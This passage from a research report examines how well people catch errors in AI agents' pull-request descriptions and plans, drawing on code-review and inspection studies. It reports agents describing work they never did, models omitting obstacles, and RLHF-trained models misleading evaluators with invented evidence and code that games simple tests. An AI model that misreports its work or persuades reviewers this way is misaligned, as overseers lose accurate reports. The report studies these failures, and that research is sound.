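That figure comes from an automatic score between 0 and 1, where anything below 0.61 counts as high inconsistency. The score combines how well the description's length suits the amount of changed code (30%), whether the agent changed the kinds of files the description mentions (40%), and whether the wording fits the type of task, such as a bug fix (30%). If a description mentions new tests but the change contains no test files, and everything else fits perfectly, the score is 0.3 + 0 + 0.3 = 0.6, which is flagged.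 A description that is far too short but otherwise perfect scores 0.7 and passes.

The score does not measure whether statements about the code's behavior are true. If an agent had written the online shop's change and added "The total always arrives in euros", the sentence would not have lowered the score.

Two of the researchers read 600 of the pull requests to test the method. The accuracy figures they report imply that 42 had clearly mismatched descriptions. The score flagged 23 of these and missed 19, and it also flagged eight descriptions that were not clear mismatches. If the unflagged descriptions in this sample were typical, the true rate of clear mismatches among all 23,247 pull requests would be about 4.6%. That is probably too high, because the researchers chose the sample to cover the whole range of scores, which overrepresents low-scoring descriptions. The 1.7% is therefore a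 rough indication of how common crude mismatches are, and it does not cover subtle ones.

Gong and colleagues also sorted 432 full or partial mismatches by type. In 45.4% of them, the description claimed work that the agent had not done. In 22.0%, it left out significant changes, and in 18.8%, it contained generic or placeholder text.

### Do reviewers notice?

Reviewers accepted 28.3% of the pull requests with high inconsistency, compared with 80.0% of the rest. Most of this gap comes from one agent, GitHub Copilot.

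| Agent | Flagged pull requests | Accepted if flagged | Accepted otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot | 234 of 2,675 (8.7%) | 3.4% | 59.4% |
| OpenAI Codex | 128 of 16,779 (0.8%) | 62.5% | 87.2% |
| Cursor | 31 of 682 (4.5%) | 67.7% | 73.3% |
| Devin | 11 of 2,891 (0.4%) | 45.5% | 58.3% |
| Claude Code | 2 of 220 (0.9%) | 50.0% | 69.3% |
| All five | 406 of 23,247 (1.7%) | 28.3% | 80.0% |
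| All except Copilot | 172 of 20,572 (0.8%) | 62% | 82% |

Without Copilot, the gap shrinks from 52 percentage points to about 20. Three-quarters of Copilot's mismatches were descriptions that claimed work it hadn't done, and reviewers accepted only eight of its 234 flagged pull requests. Many of the 234 were probably unfinished attempts. Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to check that the diff is not empty and to watch for phrases such as "I'm starting to work on it". Reviewers can reject a pull request that contains no code without studying its description closely. Flagged pull requests also drew fewer comments on average (0.37, compared with 0.64 for the others), which suggests that people closed many of them without much discussion.

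The link between inconsistency and rejection remained when the researchers adjusted for the agent, the type of task and the size of the change. So reviewers seem to act on some mismatches, or on faults that tend to accompany them, since an agent that misreports its work may also have done it badly.

Accepted pull requests that had been flagged took an average of 55.8 hours to merge, compared with 16.0 for unflagged ones. The first average covers only 115 pull requests, and a few extreme cases inflate it. The averages for individual agents cover 112 of the 115 and combine to about 34 hours, so the other three must have averaged about five weeks. Calculated the same way, the average for unflagged pull requests is about 13 hours. Gong and colleagues describe the difference as around 40 wasted hours per pull request, but this is elapsed time, and the reviewer may simply have been waiting for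 a correction.

None of these figures measures how many mismatches reviewers miss. In some of the 115 flagged pull requests that were merged, the reviewer may have noticed that the description was wrong and accepted the change because the code was good. Other reviewers may have rejected a change for a fault in the code without noticing the mismatch. The score also cannot detect the mismatches most likely to fool a reader, such as a confident but false statement about what the code does. The study counts pull requests with these mismatches as consistent, and reviewers accepted 80% of the consistent group.

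It is also unclear whether agents describe their changes less accurately than people do, because Gong and colleagues included no pull requests by people. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) compared the two and found that agents' descriptions resemble their diffs slightly more closely than people's do, in both wording and meaning. This is weak evidence of accuracy. When Gong's team used a language model that measures similarity in meaning to flag mismatches, only about 8% of the flagged descriptions were clearly wrong. An agent can also make its description resemble the diff by restating the code line by line, without explaining the reason for the change.

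### What an agent leaves out

A description can mislead by omission even if every sentence in it is accurate. In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that the two models did about as well as their predecessor on most of the company's alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as intended. But in two tests, they failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than the predecessor did. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions.

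Suppose an agent writing the free-shipping change could not open the file with the function that passes the order total, so it assumed the total was in euros. "Free shipping for orders of 50 euros or more" would still be a fair summary of the task. But if the agent had also said that it could not open the file, the reviewer would have known where to look for the defect. Human authors leave things out too, but a reviewer can ask them what they were unsure about. When an agent wrote the change, the person who submitted it may never have known about the problem.

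Longer descriptions do not necessarily solve this. Awan found that descriptions became 76.8% longer after agents arrived in a project, the only large effect that did not also appear in the comparison group. Awan interprets the increase as developers documenting their work more thoroughly, but if agents wrote much of the added text, it may show only that text has become easy to produce.

### Authors who have not read their own changes

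Reviewers at the company Newman and colleagues studied report that descriptions have improved but authors understand their changes less. Among respondents who had reviewed code before AI-assisted programming, 47% said descriptions lack necessary context less often than before, while 20% said more often. But 49% said authors are more often unable to explain or justify a change, while 26% said less often. One interviewee said that when asked about a choice in the code, authors typically answer, "AI just did this and I left it like that." Reviewers also more often spend extra time understanding poorly explained changes.

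These answers rely on people's impressions of the past, which they may misremember, and only about 240 to 320 people answered each comparison question. The 24 interviewees were less positive about descriptions than the survey respondents. Some complained that AI-written descriptions often leave out why the author made the change. Interviewees suggested that AI may have increased the number of pull requests with any description, which would explain why survey respondents reported an improvement even if many of the new descriptions are thin.

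The change in authorship also makes it harder for reviewers to decide how carefully to read. One interviewee used to review less rigorously when a colleague had a good record, but now reviews every pull request as carefully as an intern's work. A colleague's record is weak evidence of the code's quality if an agent wrote it and the colleague barely looked at it.

This also weakens the case for author preparation. An automatically generated explanation may not involve any self-check by a person, but it can still influence the reviewer. In the earlier invented example of a change with ten defects, annotation could reduce the share of remaining defects that reviewers found to 23% without letting more defects escape overall, because the author had already fixed some. If the author fixes none and reviewers still find only 23%, 7.7 defects escape, compared with four without annotation.

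Agents can do some of the checking themselves, so the true number may be lower. Meta's RACER, an agent for routine code changes, runs verification steps before submitting a change and tries again if the build or tests fail. This probably removes many simple defects, but tests will not reveal a misunderstanding that the agent has also written into them. A description that reports successful checks is also only useful if the agent ran them. Reviewers therefore need the check results as well as the agent's account of them.

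Many developers would like authors to go back to checking their own code. Newman and colleagues asked which of 14 measures, not counting AI review, had helped most with review problems. The most popular was expecting authors to review their own changes before submitting them, which 27% placed in their top two. Authors can meet this expectation by reading the code or by running an AI reviewer on it. Running an AI reviewer may well improve the code, but the author could still be unable to explain it.

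### What reviewers want when they think an AI wrote the change

*Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) asked 239 practitioners in 31 countries matching questions about how they review changes written by people and changes written mostly by AI. Most (64.9%) said they start with less trust in AI-written changes, and 61.1% said they require more evidence before approving them.

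| Reviewers' answers | Human-written | AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| Approve mainly after reasoning through all critical cases | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| Approve mainly because tests cover the risky behavior | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| Approve mainly because of an explanation | 15.9% | 8.8% |
| Block the change if part of it remains uncertain | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| Stop reviewing if it is unclear who is responsible | 14.6% | 29.3% |

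Respondents were less willing to rely on tests as a reason to approve a change when AI wrote it, yet more of them said they would run or inspect those tests (65.0%, compared with 52.1% for human-written changes). This makes sense if the agent wrote the tests too. A test can pass because the code is right or because the agent made the same mistake in both places, so the reviewer has to read the test to find out what it proves. Respondents also relied less on explanations for AI-written changes, though that difference could be due to chance. But when they ranked the activities that take up their time, they put understanding the change's purpose from its description lower for AI-written changes, and running the code higher.

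They also wanted different information from the submitter when AI had written the change. For human-written changes, 70.3% chose a clear statement of purpose and constraints as one of the most useful things to have at the start, compared with 47.7% for AI-written ones. The share who wanted a summary of which parts were AI-generated rose from 11.7% to 35.6%, and the share who wanted the submitter to state "I can explain and maintain this change" rose from 16.3% to 33.9%. The share who wanted only a named maintainer stayed about the same. Rahman, Alam and colleagues conclude that reviewers want someone who can answer for the evidence, and that a label disclosing AI use is not enough.

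If reviewers behaved as they say, a misleading description would do less harm on an AI-written change than on a human-written one, because they would rely on it less and check more for themselves. But people answered about both kinds of change side by side, which may have led them to exaggerate the difference, and stricter review is also the more respectable answer. Rahman, Alam and colleagues cite an experiment that measured actual decisions. Singh and colleagues asked 385 developers whether to accept a proposed revision labeled as the work of either a human or an AI. The label had no clear effect, but developers accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was more complex, so complexity appears to have mattered more than any extra suspicion of AI.

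## How well do people catch errors in AI-written plans?

People approving a plan usually have to judge it from the description alone, because the code they could run in a code review doesn't exist yet. Only a few experiments have measured how well people do this, mostly with short plans for everyday tasks.

### Where people approve plans

Coding agents are the most common case. *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways* (Kumar, Dutta and colleagues, 2026) lists Claude Code, VSCode Agent Mode, Cursor and Cline as tools with a "plan mode", in which the programmer and the agent agree on a plan before the agent starts work. For the online shop, the plan might be to find the function that computes shipping, add the 50-euro limit, write tests and run them. Each step sounds sensible, but none mentions that the order total arrives in cents.

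Some researchers would have people approve far more consequential plans. In *the open agency model*, Drexler proposes that some AI models suggest a variety of plans, others criticize and compare them, and people choose among them. Separate agents then carry out the chosen plan in small steps, within a set budget and schedule. His examples include building a factory and developing a drug. He argues against building a single powerful AI system that both plans and acts. He also says that people need to understand the proposals, but have less need to understand how the models arrived at them.

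Drexler writes that "poorly explained plans are good candidates for rejection". That rule would remove some bad plans, but not well-explained ones. One commenter on his post objected that developers would also need evidence from inside the model that a readable plan isn't deceptive. Another pointed out that reading proposals takes time and that choosing one conveys little about what a person wants. Picking one plan out of 16 provides as much information as four yes-or-no answers. This commenter would put more weight on repeated feedback than on a final choice.

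### Flawed plans earned as much trust as sound ones

Drexler's proposal depends on people being able to tell good plans from bad ones, at least with help. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested whether people could do this without help from AI critics. The researchers recruited 347 people through Prolific, a platform for paid online studies, and gave them six everyday tasks in a simulation. The results cover 248 of these people, because the researchers excluded those who failed attention checks and a few outliers. For each task, the language model GPT-3.5 had written a plan of more than ten steps, counting sub-steps. Three of the six plans were flawed.

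About half of the participants could edit the plans. Separately, about half could approve or correct each action as the agent carried out the plan, while for the rest the agent carried it out automatically. Everyone said whether they trusted each plan to produce a correct outcome. The researchers counted this judgment as correct if the person trusted a sound plan or distrusted a flawed one.

These results are for the people who could not edit. The ranges cover the two groups, with and without control over the agent's actions. The last column shows how often the agent succeeded when everything was automatic.

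| Task | Flaw in the plan | Judged the plan correctly | Automatic runs that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | Two transactions in one step | 11–20% | 0% |
| Pay off a credit card | No step to look up the full card number | 11–21% | 78% |
| Book a TV repair | An extra step that the agent can't carry out | 3–10% | 44% |
| Set alarms | None | 94–97% | 95% |
| Book flights | None | 84–87% | 98% |
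| Plan a trip to Japan | None | 81% | 6% |

Only 3% to 21% of participants judged the flawed plans correctly, compared with 81% to 97% for the sound ones. Participants trusted nearly every plan, so their high scores on the sound ones don't show skill. Across both groups, they trusted about 87% of the flawed plans and about 87% of the sound ones, so their approval provided almost no information about whether a plan was good. The persuaded reviewers in the earlier invented example likewise accepted sound and faulty changes at the same rate.

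Some of the flaws were hard to see. In the currency task, the user wanted to buy 10,000 euros and sell 5,000 dollars, and the plan covered both in detail. But the agent took only one action for each main step, and both transactions were in the same step, so it made only the first. Participants had learned this rule in a tutorial. To notice the flaw, they had to apply the rule to a plan that otherwise looked fine, much as a reviewer has to combine separate parts of the code to find a delocalized defect.

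Other flaws were arguably minor. The credit-card plan had no step to find the full card number from its last five digits, but the agent still completed the task in 78% of the automatic runs. People were asked about the outcome, so those who trusted this plan were usually right, but the researchers scored them as wrong. The TV plan ended with a step to send the user the reservation number, which the agent had no action for. In the run that He and colleagues describe, the agent submitted the repair request a second time instead.

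The currency plan is the clearest test because it could not succeed as written, yet 80% to 89% of people trusted it. This is strong evidence that ordinary users can trust a plausible plan that won't work, but not a good estimate of how often they would do so outside the study. Participants earned about £8 an hour, plus 5 pence for each good plan or correct result, and the transactions involved no real money. People moving their own savings would probably read more carefully, but they might also know less about how the agent works because they wouldn't have had the study's tutorial.

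The design also leaves the role of risk unclear, because all three flawed plans were for tasks that people in a pilot study considered riskier, and all the sound plans were for less risky ones. Current models probably make fewer mistakes of this kind than GPT-3.5, but the remaining ones may be harder to notice.

### Editing the plan and watching the agent

People who could edit the plans judged only 7% to 27% of the flawed ones correctly, which was no better than people who couldn't edit, even though changing a plan requires working through it. They also made the sound plans worse. On the 1-to-5 quality scale used by He et al., the average for those plans fell from 5.0 to between 4.3 and 4.8, depending on the task and group. In the alarm task, the agent's success rate when it then acted automatically fell from 95% to 75%.

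Editing did improve the currency plan somewhat. Its average quality rose from 2.0 to about 2.3, and the agent's success rate rose from zero to between 10% and 13%, so nearly nine in ten people still did not fix the plan.

The buttons for adding, splitting and deleting steps may have encouraged unnecessary changes by suggesting that something needed fixing. Of the 121 people who could edit, 104 changed at least one plan. They deleted steps 394 times and added them 183 times. Some participants complained about too much detail, so they may have deleted steps that looked redundant but contained information the agent needed.

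Control over the agent's individual actions helped most with the Japan trip, where the plan was sound but the agent tended to pick an itinerary that did not match the request. Among people with unedited plans, this control raised the success rate from 6% to 23%. It did not help with the currency task, because users could not add the missing transaction once the agent had started. He et al. conclude that involving users in execution helps more consistently than involving them in planning. However, the average success rate was similar in all four groups (47% to 56%), and involvement at either stage increased users' mental load.

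In 717 cases where the final plan was sound, the agent still got the task wrong 235 times, or about a third. Newer agents are much more capable, but 12 researchers and engineers interviewed for *Atlas* (October 2026) said that written plans did not fully specify the choices the agents made along the way. They use coding agents daily or almost daily, in runs that can last over 19 hours. A programmer could therefore approve the online shop's plan after careful thought and still get code that confuses euros with cents, because the plan didn't mention the unit.

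### Training for approval can make errors more convincing

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way of training language models, may make their mistakes harder to spot. People rate a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and developers train the first model to score well on those predictions. If the raters overlook certain errors, the model can get high scores by making those errors.

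Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this on reading questions and programming problems. They asked 35 people experienced in reading and question-answering, and 10 engineering and computer science students, to judge outputs from models before and after this kind of training. The evaluators did not know which model had produced an answer, and they earned more for correct judgments.

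After the models were trained, people approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of their outputs, but the outputs were barely more often correct. The evaluators also became worse at recognizing wrong outputs, although nobody had instructed the models to mislead anyone. On the reading questions, the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% in one version of the training and from 46.7% to 70.2% in another. The share of wrong programs they accepted rose by 18.3 percentage points.

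The trained models had learned to defend wrong answers with selective or invented evidence. Their faulty programs were less readable and more often passed the tests that evaluators wrote. The higher pass rate follows fairly directly from the training. Evaluators in a pilot had written only 2.4 simple tests per program on average, so Wen and colleagues imitated them by rewarding any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem. The model could therefore learn to mislead people by satisfying the checks they usually make, without needing to understand the people themselves.

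Time pressure probably contributed. The reading passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), which would take most people around 15 minutes to read, but the evaluators had three minutes. So they often had to judge a confident argument they couldn't fully check. A person approving a long plan in little time is in a similar position, but someone with time to check might do much better than these evaluators.

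The experiment used small models by today's standards, and it tested answers and programs, not plans. It shows what can happen when developers train a model to win approval, but it doesn't measure how often current models mislead their users. More recent tests have also looked at what models leave out. In November 2026, for example, OpenAI found that its new models more often failed to mention obstacles to their work. Users' approval of plans would be a convenient signal for training agents, but a company that used it would run the same risk of teaching them to write convincing plans rather than good ones.

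### Can questions make people look harder?

In the study by He and colleagues, participants had to find flaws on their own. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested whether questions about a plan help people find flaws. Their 214 participants worked through five writing tasks, such as analyzing product reviews. For each task, they saw an AI-generated plan of up to six steps and a draft based on it. Three of the plans contained a planted error that carried over into the draft: a wrong step in one, a missing essential step in another, and irrelevant steps in the third.

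Participants rated how ready the work was, and then what happened depended on their group.

| Group | What participants did before their final rating |
|---|---|
| Assumptions | Picked a step and said what the AI had assumed in it |
| What if | Named the most critical step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed |
| Both | Answered both kinds of question |
| Control | Clicked a button to proceed |

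Participants then rated the work again and wrote feedback, which the researchers used to judge whether participants had noticed the error. Ghosh and colleagues use "overreliance" to mean accepting a faulty plan or draft.

Overreliance was lowest in the assumptions group and highest in the what-if group, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.008). Asking both kinds of question brought no clear benefit. The groups reported about the same overall mental load. Ghosh and colleagues suggest that people can look for an assumption within a single step, whereas a what-if question requires them to imagine a different course of events and trace its consequences through the rest of the plan.

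However, no group differed clearly from the control group. The main results therefore show that assumption questions work better than what-if questions, but not that they work better than no questions.

The paper's appendix makes this harder to interpret. Its analysis, which adjusts for differences between people and tasks, puts accuracy at 33% with assumption questions and 52% without them, reversing the order in the main results. It also makes the tasks with planted errors look easier than the others, although the main results show they were harder. The adjusted analysis may have predicted mistakes instead of correct judgments, in which case the true figures would be 67% and 48%, a substantial benefit from the questions. The paper does not explain the reversal, so relying on either pair of numbers would be unwise.

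People's impressions were a poor guide to what worked. Ghosh and colleagues report that participants rated the combination of what-if and assumption questions as significantly more helpful than either kind alone, even though it did not clearly reduce overreliance. Participants also rated what-if questions as more helpful than assumption questions, but that difference was not statistically clear. In separate interviews with 12 people who tried both kinds, six preferred the assumption questions overall and four preferred the what-if questions.

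The interviews also suggest that people often neglect a plan when they can look at a result. Five of the 12 participants looked at the draft first, and three used the plan only for occasional reference. Both kinds of question sent people back to steps they had skipped. One participant was unsure how to start checking a draft, but noticed while answering an assumption question that the AI seemed to rely on information the task had not provided.

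The assumption questions may also have given participants some of the answer. For each step, an AI model had prepared multiple-choice questions that spelled out possible assumptions, while the what-if questions followed a fixed template. Someone who reads "The AI assumed that order totals are in euros" learns what to check without having to think of it. That could be useful in a real tool, but the AI that prepares the options would have to identify which assumptions matter.

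### How often users reject plans

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives the best available figure from real-world use. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents, but only 3% of permission prompts, which ask whether the agent may take a single action, such as running a command.

Programmers rejected 39% of plans, which suggests that they engage with plans, and more critically than He's participants, who distrusted only about 13%. This makes sense for people who know their own project and have to live with the result. But Anthropic does not report how many of the rejected plans were flawed, and some users may reject a sound plan because they have changed their minds or want a different approach. If 30 of every 100 plans are flawed, users who reject 39 might catch all 30, or they might reject flawed and sound plans at the same rate and catch only about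 12.

Anthropic tested how often people catch dangerous permission prompts by replacing one prompt in each of 1,053 paid testers' sessions with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers blocked it. The share fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers were not working on their own projects, and Anthropic published the result to support replacing these prompts with an automatic check. Still, the decline suggests that people stop reading when they have to approve many routine requests in a row. It does not show what happens within a single long plan.

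Kumar and colleagues built a plan mode for Microsoft Excel and watched 24 people use it. Ten people changed the first plan they saw, and only two edited it directly, although 14 spoke positively about being able to do so. People were much more responsive when the agent asked them questions, answering 88 of 99. Of their new requirements, 37% came from these answers and 7% came up after they had seen a plan.

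The plans may have needed little correction because the agent asked its questions first and based the plans on the answers. The researchers also planted no errors, and tasks such as making a personal budget have no single right answer, so the result does not show that people read the plans carelessly. But it suggests that a person who accepts a plan without comment may still have preferences that a direct question would bring out.

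### Nobody has tested plan length

No published study appears to have varied a plan's length or level of detail while keeping its errors the same. Comparing the existing studies can't isolate the effect of length or detail, because they also differ in their tasks, errors and measures of success. For example, the plans in He's study had more than ten steps, and participants were very poor at judging the flawed ones, but those flaws might have been just as hard to notice in a four-step plan.

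Designers already favor short plans. Kumar and colleagues limited theirs to seven one-sentence steps to make them easy to read and edit, and told the agent to leave out low-level details of how it would do the work. They did not compare these plans with longer ones, and a short plan may omit the detail that would have revealed a mistake. In the online shop's plan, such a limit would likely remove the fact that totals arrive in cents.

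## What do the code review findings predict for approving long AI-written plans?

Without experiments on plan length, expectations have to come from code review and other related work. The code review studies suggest four predictions, each of which an experiment could refute. They are more specific than "long plans are hard to check", which would fit almost any result.

| Prediction | Test | The prediction fails if |
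|---|---|---|
| Length: people catch a smaller share of the flaws in longer plans | Plant the same flaws in a 6-step plan and a 30-step plan | People catch at least as large a share in the long plan |
| Distance: people most often miss flaws that are spread over distant steps | Put two contradictory steps side by side in one version and 20 steps apart in another | As many people notice the contradiction in both |
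| Position: later steps get less scrutiny | Move a flawed step from the start of the plan to the end | People read it as carefully and catch the flaw as often |
| Framing: a favorable summary changes which questions people ask | Randomly attach a neutral or a favorable summary to the same plan, and record the questions | Both groups ask much the same questions |

The length test should have no time limit. With a ten-minute limit, readers of the long plan would have less time for each step, so a lower score might show only that hurried people miss more. That would be worth knowing, since people at work are often in a hurry, but it is a narrower claim.

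The planted flaws also have to be ones that people can find in a short plan. Most participants in He and colleagues' experiment trusted the flawed plans. If hardly anyone catches a flaw in a six-step plan, adding 24 steps can't lower that share by much. The test would then appear to refute the prediction only because the flaws were too hard to find.

### How many flaws survive?

Suppose a plan has k flaws and its reader catches each one with probability d. On average, the reader catches k × d flaws and misses k × (1 − d). The table sets d to 59% and 35%, the rates Baum and colleagues measured for small and larger code changes. Nobody knows the rates for plans, so the numbers are only an illustration.

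| | Flaws (k) | Chance of catching each (d) | Caught | Surviving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short plan | 3 | 59% | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| Long plan | 10 | 35% | 3.5 | 6.5 |
| Long plan in parts, if splitting restores detection | 10 | 59% | 5.9 | 4.1 |
| Long plan in parts, if it does not | 10 | 35% | 3.5 | 6.5 |

The reader of the long plan catches about twice as many flaws as the reader of the short one, but misses more than five times as many. Someone who has just found three or four mistakes may well feel that the check was thorough. Larger changes also drew more objections in open-source projects, and Baum and colleagues suspect a similar reason. They think those changes contained more defects and that reviewers found a smaller share of them.

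Splitting the plan prevents at most 2.4 flaws from getting through review. The 4.1 that still get through are more than three times as many as with the short plan, because splitting the work doesn't remove any of the ten flaws in it. A plan that does less will usually contain fewer flaws.

Splitting a plan, like splitting code, can hide flaws that span two parts. Suppose that readers of the separate parts catch 59% of the flaws within a part but none of those that span parts. If four of the ten flaws span parts, about 6.5 survive (0.41 × 6 + 4). Splitting then doesn't reduce the number of surviving flaws, even though readers catch more of the other six.

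A reader needs to notice only one serious flaw to send a plan back. If the reader catches each flaw independently of the others, the chance of noticing at least one is 1 − (1 − d)^k, or 93% for the short plan and 99% for the long one. People would therefore reject the long plan slightly more often, despite being worse at finding each flaw in it. If the agent then fixes only the flaws they noticed, an average of 6.5 remain in the long plan. So a high rejection rate, such as the 39% that Anthropic reports for plans in Claude Code, is a poor guide to how many flaws remain.

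The chances are probably not independent. Someone who skims a plan may miss everything, and someone who knows the project may catch most of it, so the 99% is too optimistic. Readers also differ in what they notice. *An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections* (Porter, Siy and colleagues, 1997) found that inspectors at the telecommunications company Lucent often reported completely different defects in the same code. Two people with the same d could therefore miss different flaws in the same plan.

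### Inspections of design and requirements documents

Approving a plan is more like inspecting a requirements or design document than reviewing code. Before writing code, software teams often write a requirements document, which describes what the program must do, and a design document, which describes how it will do it. Their inspectors read text and diagrams about a program that doesn't exist yet.

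Raz and Yaung (1997) studied documents of this kind and found that inspectors are more effective with less material. Laitenberger, Leszak and colleagues (1999), in *Evaluating a Causal Model of Review Factors in an Industrial Setting*, cite the same study as finding that reviews without sufficient preparation were not fully effective. Neither they nor Baum and colleagues give the size of these effects, so estimates have to come from other studies.

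*An Analysis of Defect Densities Found During Software Inspections*, by Kelly, Sherif and Hops, covers 203 inspections from 1987 to 1990 at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which runs unmanned space missions. Only 34 of the inspections were of code. The rest were of requirements, designs and test documents. On average, a team covered 35 pages and found 17 defects, four of them major. The more pages a team covered in one inspection, the fewer defects it found per page.

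Defects per page have the same weakness as defects per line in the Cisco study, since longer documents may contain fewer defects on each page. But JPL limited meetings to two hours, which may explain the drop. A team with 20 pages could spend six minutes on each, while a team with 80 pages had only a minute and a half. JPL advised its teams to cover no more than 40 pages. Pace was also more strongly related to minor defects than to major ones, so hurried teams may have started missing minor defects first.

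Laitenberger and colleagues analyzed 340 reviews at a Lucent site in Nuremberg (145 of specifications, 94 of designs and 101 of code). The typical specification had 24 pages. For specifications and code, the hours reviewers spent preparing alone predicted the number of defects found much better than length did. For designs, the two were about equally good predictors.

Reviewers did not prepare much longer for longer documents. Length accounted for only about 3% of the variation in preparation time for specifications, 24% for designs and 8% for code, with both length and time measured on a logarithmic scale. If the two varied by about the same amount on that scale, reviewers spent only about 12% more time preparing for a specification twice as long, and about 40% more for a design twice as long. Their time per page would then have fallen by about 44% for specifications and 30% for designs.

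That fits the prediction about length, but the study counted the defects reviewers found, not the share of all defects they caught. It may also exaggerate the benefit of preparation, because reviewers who find many defects spend time writing them down. Preparation time leveled off as documents grew. Laitenberger and colleagues attribute this to fatigue rather than a cap on the number of reviewers, which did not fit what they knew of the company. But they also mention that deadlines limit preparation, which could produce the same pattern in reviewers who were not tired.

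The largest collection of records provides weaker support than its size suggests. In *Interim Report on Heuristics about Inspection Parameters*, Shull and Seaman (2008) gathered data on 2,529 NASA inspections of requirements, designs, code and other material. NASA recommends a range for how many pages a team covers per hour, and 627 of the inspections had the data to check this.

| Period | Average defects found at the recommended pace | Average defects found at other paces |
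|---|---|---|
| Before 1995 | 15.6 | 7.4 |
| 1995 and later | 4.4 | 4.1 |
| Both periods | 13.8 | 6.5 |

Teams that kept to the recommended pace found about twice as many defects overall, but the newer records show practically no difference. Only 23 of the newer inspections kept to the pace, so a moderate benefit could have gone unnoticed. In the older result, defects may partly have caused the slower pace, because teams discuss them in the meeting and a document full of them takes longer per page however carefully people read it. Inspections that kept to the pace also took an average of 15.3 staff hours, compared with 5.4 for the others.

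The NASA records don't support a firm limit on the length of a session either. Teams that met for more than two hours found an average of 23.6 defects, compared with 7.1 in shorter meetings. The long meetings may have covered larger or worse documents, so this difference doesn't show that people stay alert for hours. A later analysis of NASA data, *Evaluating Heuristics for Planning Effective and Efficient Inspections*, supports raising the recommended number of pages per hour. It also concludes that planners may have to choose between finding more defects and finding them with less effort.

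These inspectors all worked with colleagues, whereas a person approving an AI's plan often works alone. At JPL, teams found about three times as many defects per page of code as single reviewers did. But when Porter and colleagues randomly assigned one, two or four reviewers to code inspections at Lucent, team size made no significant difference. This is the better comparison because the assignment was random, so working alone may not be much of a handicap for an experienced reader. However, Lucent's reviewers were trained professionals, unlike many users of AI agents.

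### How a plan differs from a diff

A reviewer who doubts the author's description of a change can check it against the diff, which the review tool produces from the files. A plan is itself the author's description, and there is no diff to check it against because the agent hasn't acted yet. If the plan comes with a summary, the reader can compare the two, but the same system wrote both and may have made the same mistake in both.

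The reader may be able to compare the plan with other things, such as the online shop's existing code or the owners' request. To check the plan's assumptions against the code, though, the reader has to understand the code without relying on the agent to explain it.

NASA's inspection standard (2013) guards against a similar problem by barring authors from presenting their own documents at the inspection meeting. A colleague paraphrases each section for the team instead. NASA's reason is that authors tend to read out what they meant instead of what the text states, but it cites no experiment that tested the rule. When an AI agent presents a plan, nobody else paraphrases the steps unless the user does.

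The length of a diff depends on how much code changed, but an agent can describe the same work in six steps or 60. A plan may therefore be long because it involves more work or because it describes the work in more detail. More work probably means more flaws, while more detail may leave the number of flaws unchanged but makes more of them visible.

Suppose an agent has made ten mistaken assumptions about a task. A brief plan reveals five of them, and the reader catches 59% of those five, so about seven mistakes go uncaught. A detailed plan reveals all ten, and the reader catches 35%, so 6.5 go uncaught. At these rates, the brief plan leaves fewer uncaught mistakes only if it reveals at least six of the ten. Readers could therefore catch a larger share of the flaws visible in a shorter plan and still miss more mistakes overall.

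Many flaws in documents are omissions. In *Full Life-Cycle Defect Management Assessment*, Shull, Feldman and colleagues (2007) drew up separate lists of defect types for NASA's code and requirements. The code list includes faulty logic and variables with wrong starting values, while the requirements list includes unclear wording, contradictions and missing information. When they converted older records to the requirements list, they classed problems with reliability, interfaces and the use of data as missing information, because they assumed that was usually the cause. The shop's plan has this kind of flaw, since it doesn't give the unit of the order total. A reader can't find the omission by checking each sentence, because every sentence is true.

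More detail doesn't guarantee that people will notice a flaw, though. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied people checking the work of an agent that operates a computer. The display listed the agent's steps with summaries in between, but participants missed small errors that had a large impact. They were checking completed actions rather than plans, but the result shows that people can miss an error that is on the screen.

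A plan can't be run, which is a disadvantage for catching mistakes that would make a program crash at once. This may matter less for subtler mistakes, because running code helps only people who know what to test. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people worked on programming tasks with an agent whose output was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly broken and sometimes wrong without any outward sign. Participants were often very confident even when they missed the hidden defects. They ran generic checks that could not expose the problem, or misread evidence that did.

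The length of a step also doesn't indicate how much harm it can do. "Delete the old customer records" is shorter than instructions for formatting a report. A single line of code can be just as harmful, but a team can often restore the previous version before users are affected. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), agents can take actions that are costly or irreversible, and people can't reliably catch such errors by reviewing the output alone. Most of the 6.5 surviving flaws in the long plan might only waste an afternoon, while one might erase the shop's order history. So instead of just counting a plan's surviving flaws, it would be better to multiply each flaw's chance of surviving by the harm it would do.

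Plans also have the advantage of being in ordinary language, so the shop's owners can read one even if they can't read code. They might notice that a plan applies free shipping to foreign orders, which a programmer would have no reason to question. But ordinary language is easy to misunderstand. Unclear wording was among the most common defects at JPL. Inspections there found the most defects per page in requirements documents, about six times as many as in code according to the curve that Kelly, Sherif and Hops fitted to their data. Inspectors may find more in prose because it is easier to check, or because it contains more mistakes.

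The more important advantage is that people can question a plan before it does any harm. JPL spent an average of half an hour fixing a defect found in an inspection, while one of its projects reported 5 to 17 hours for each defect found in formal testing. An agent can also ask questions itself. The workflow in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) has an agent review a plan for ambiguities before carrying it out. If a choice with serious consequences is still open, the agent asks the user before doing any work that depends on it. This works for choices the agent recognizes, but an agent that assumes totals are in euros has no reason to ask about the currency.

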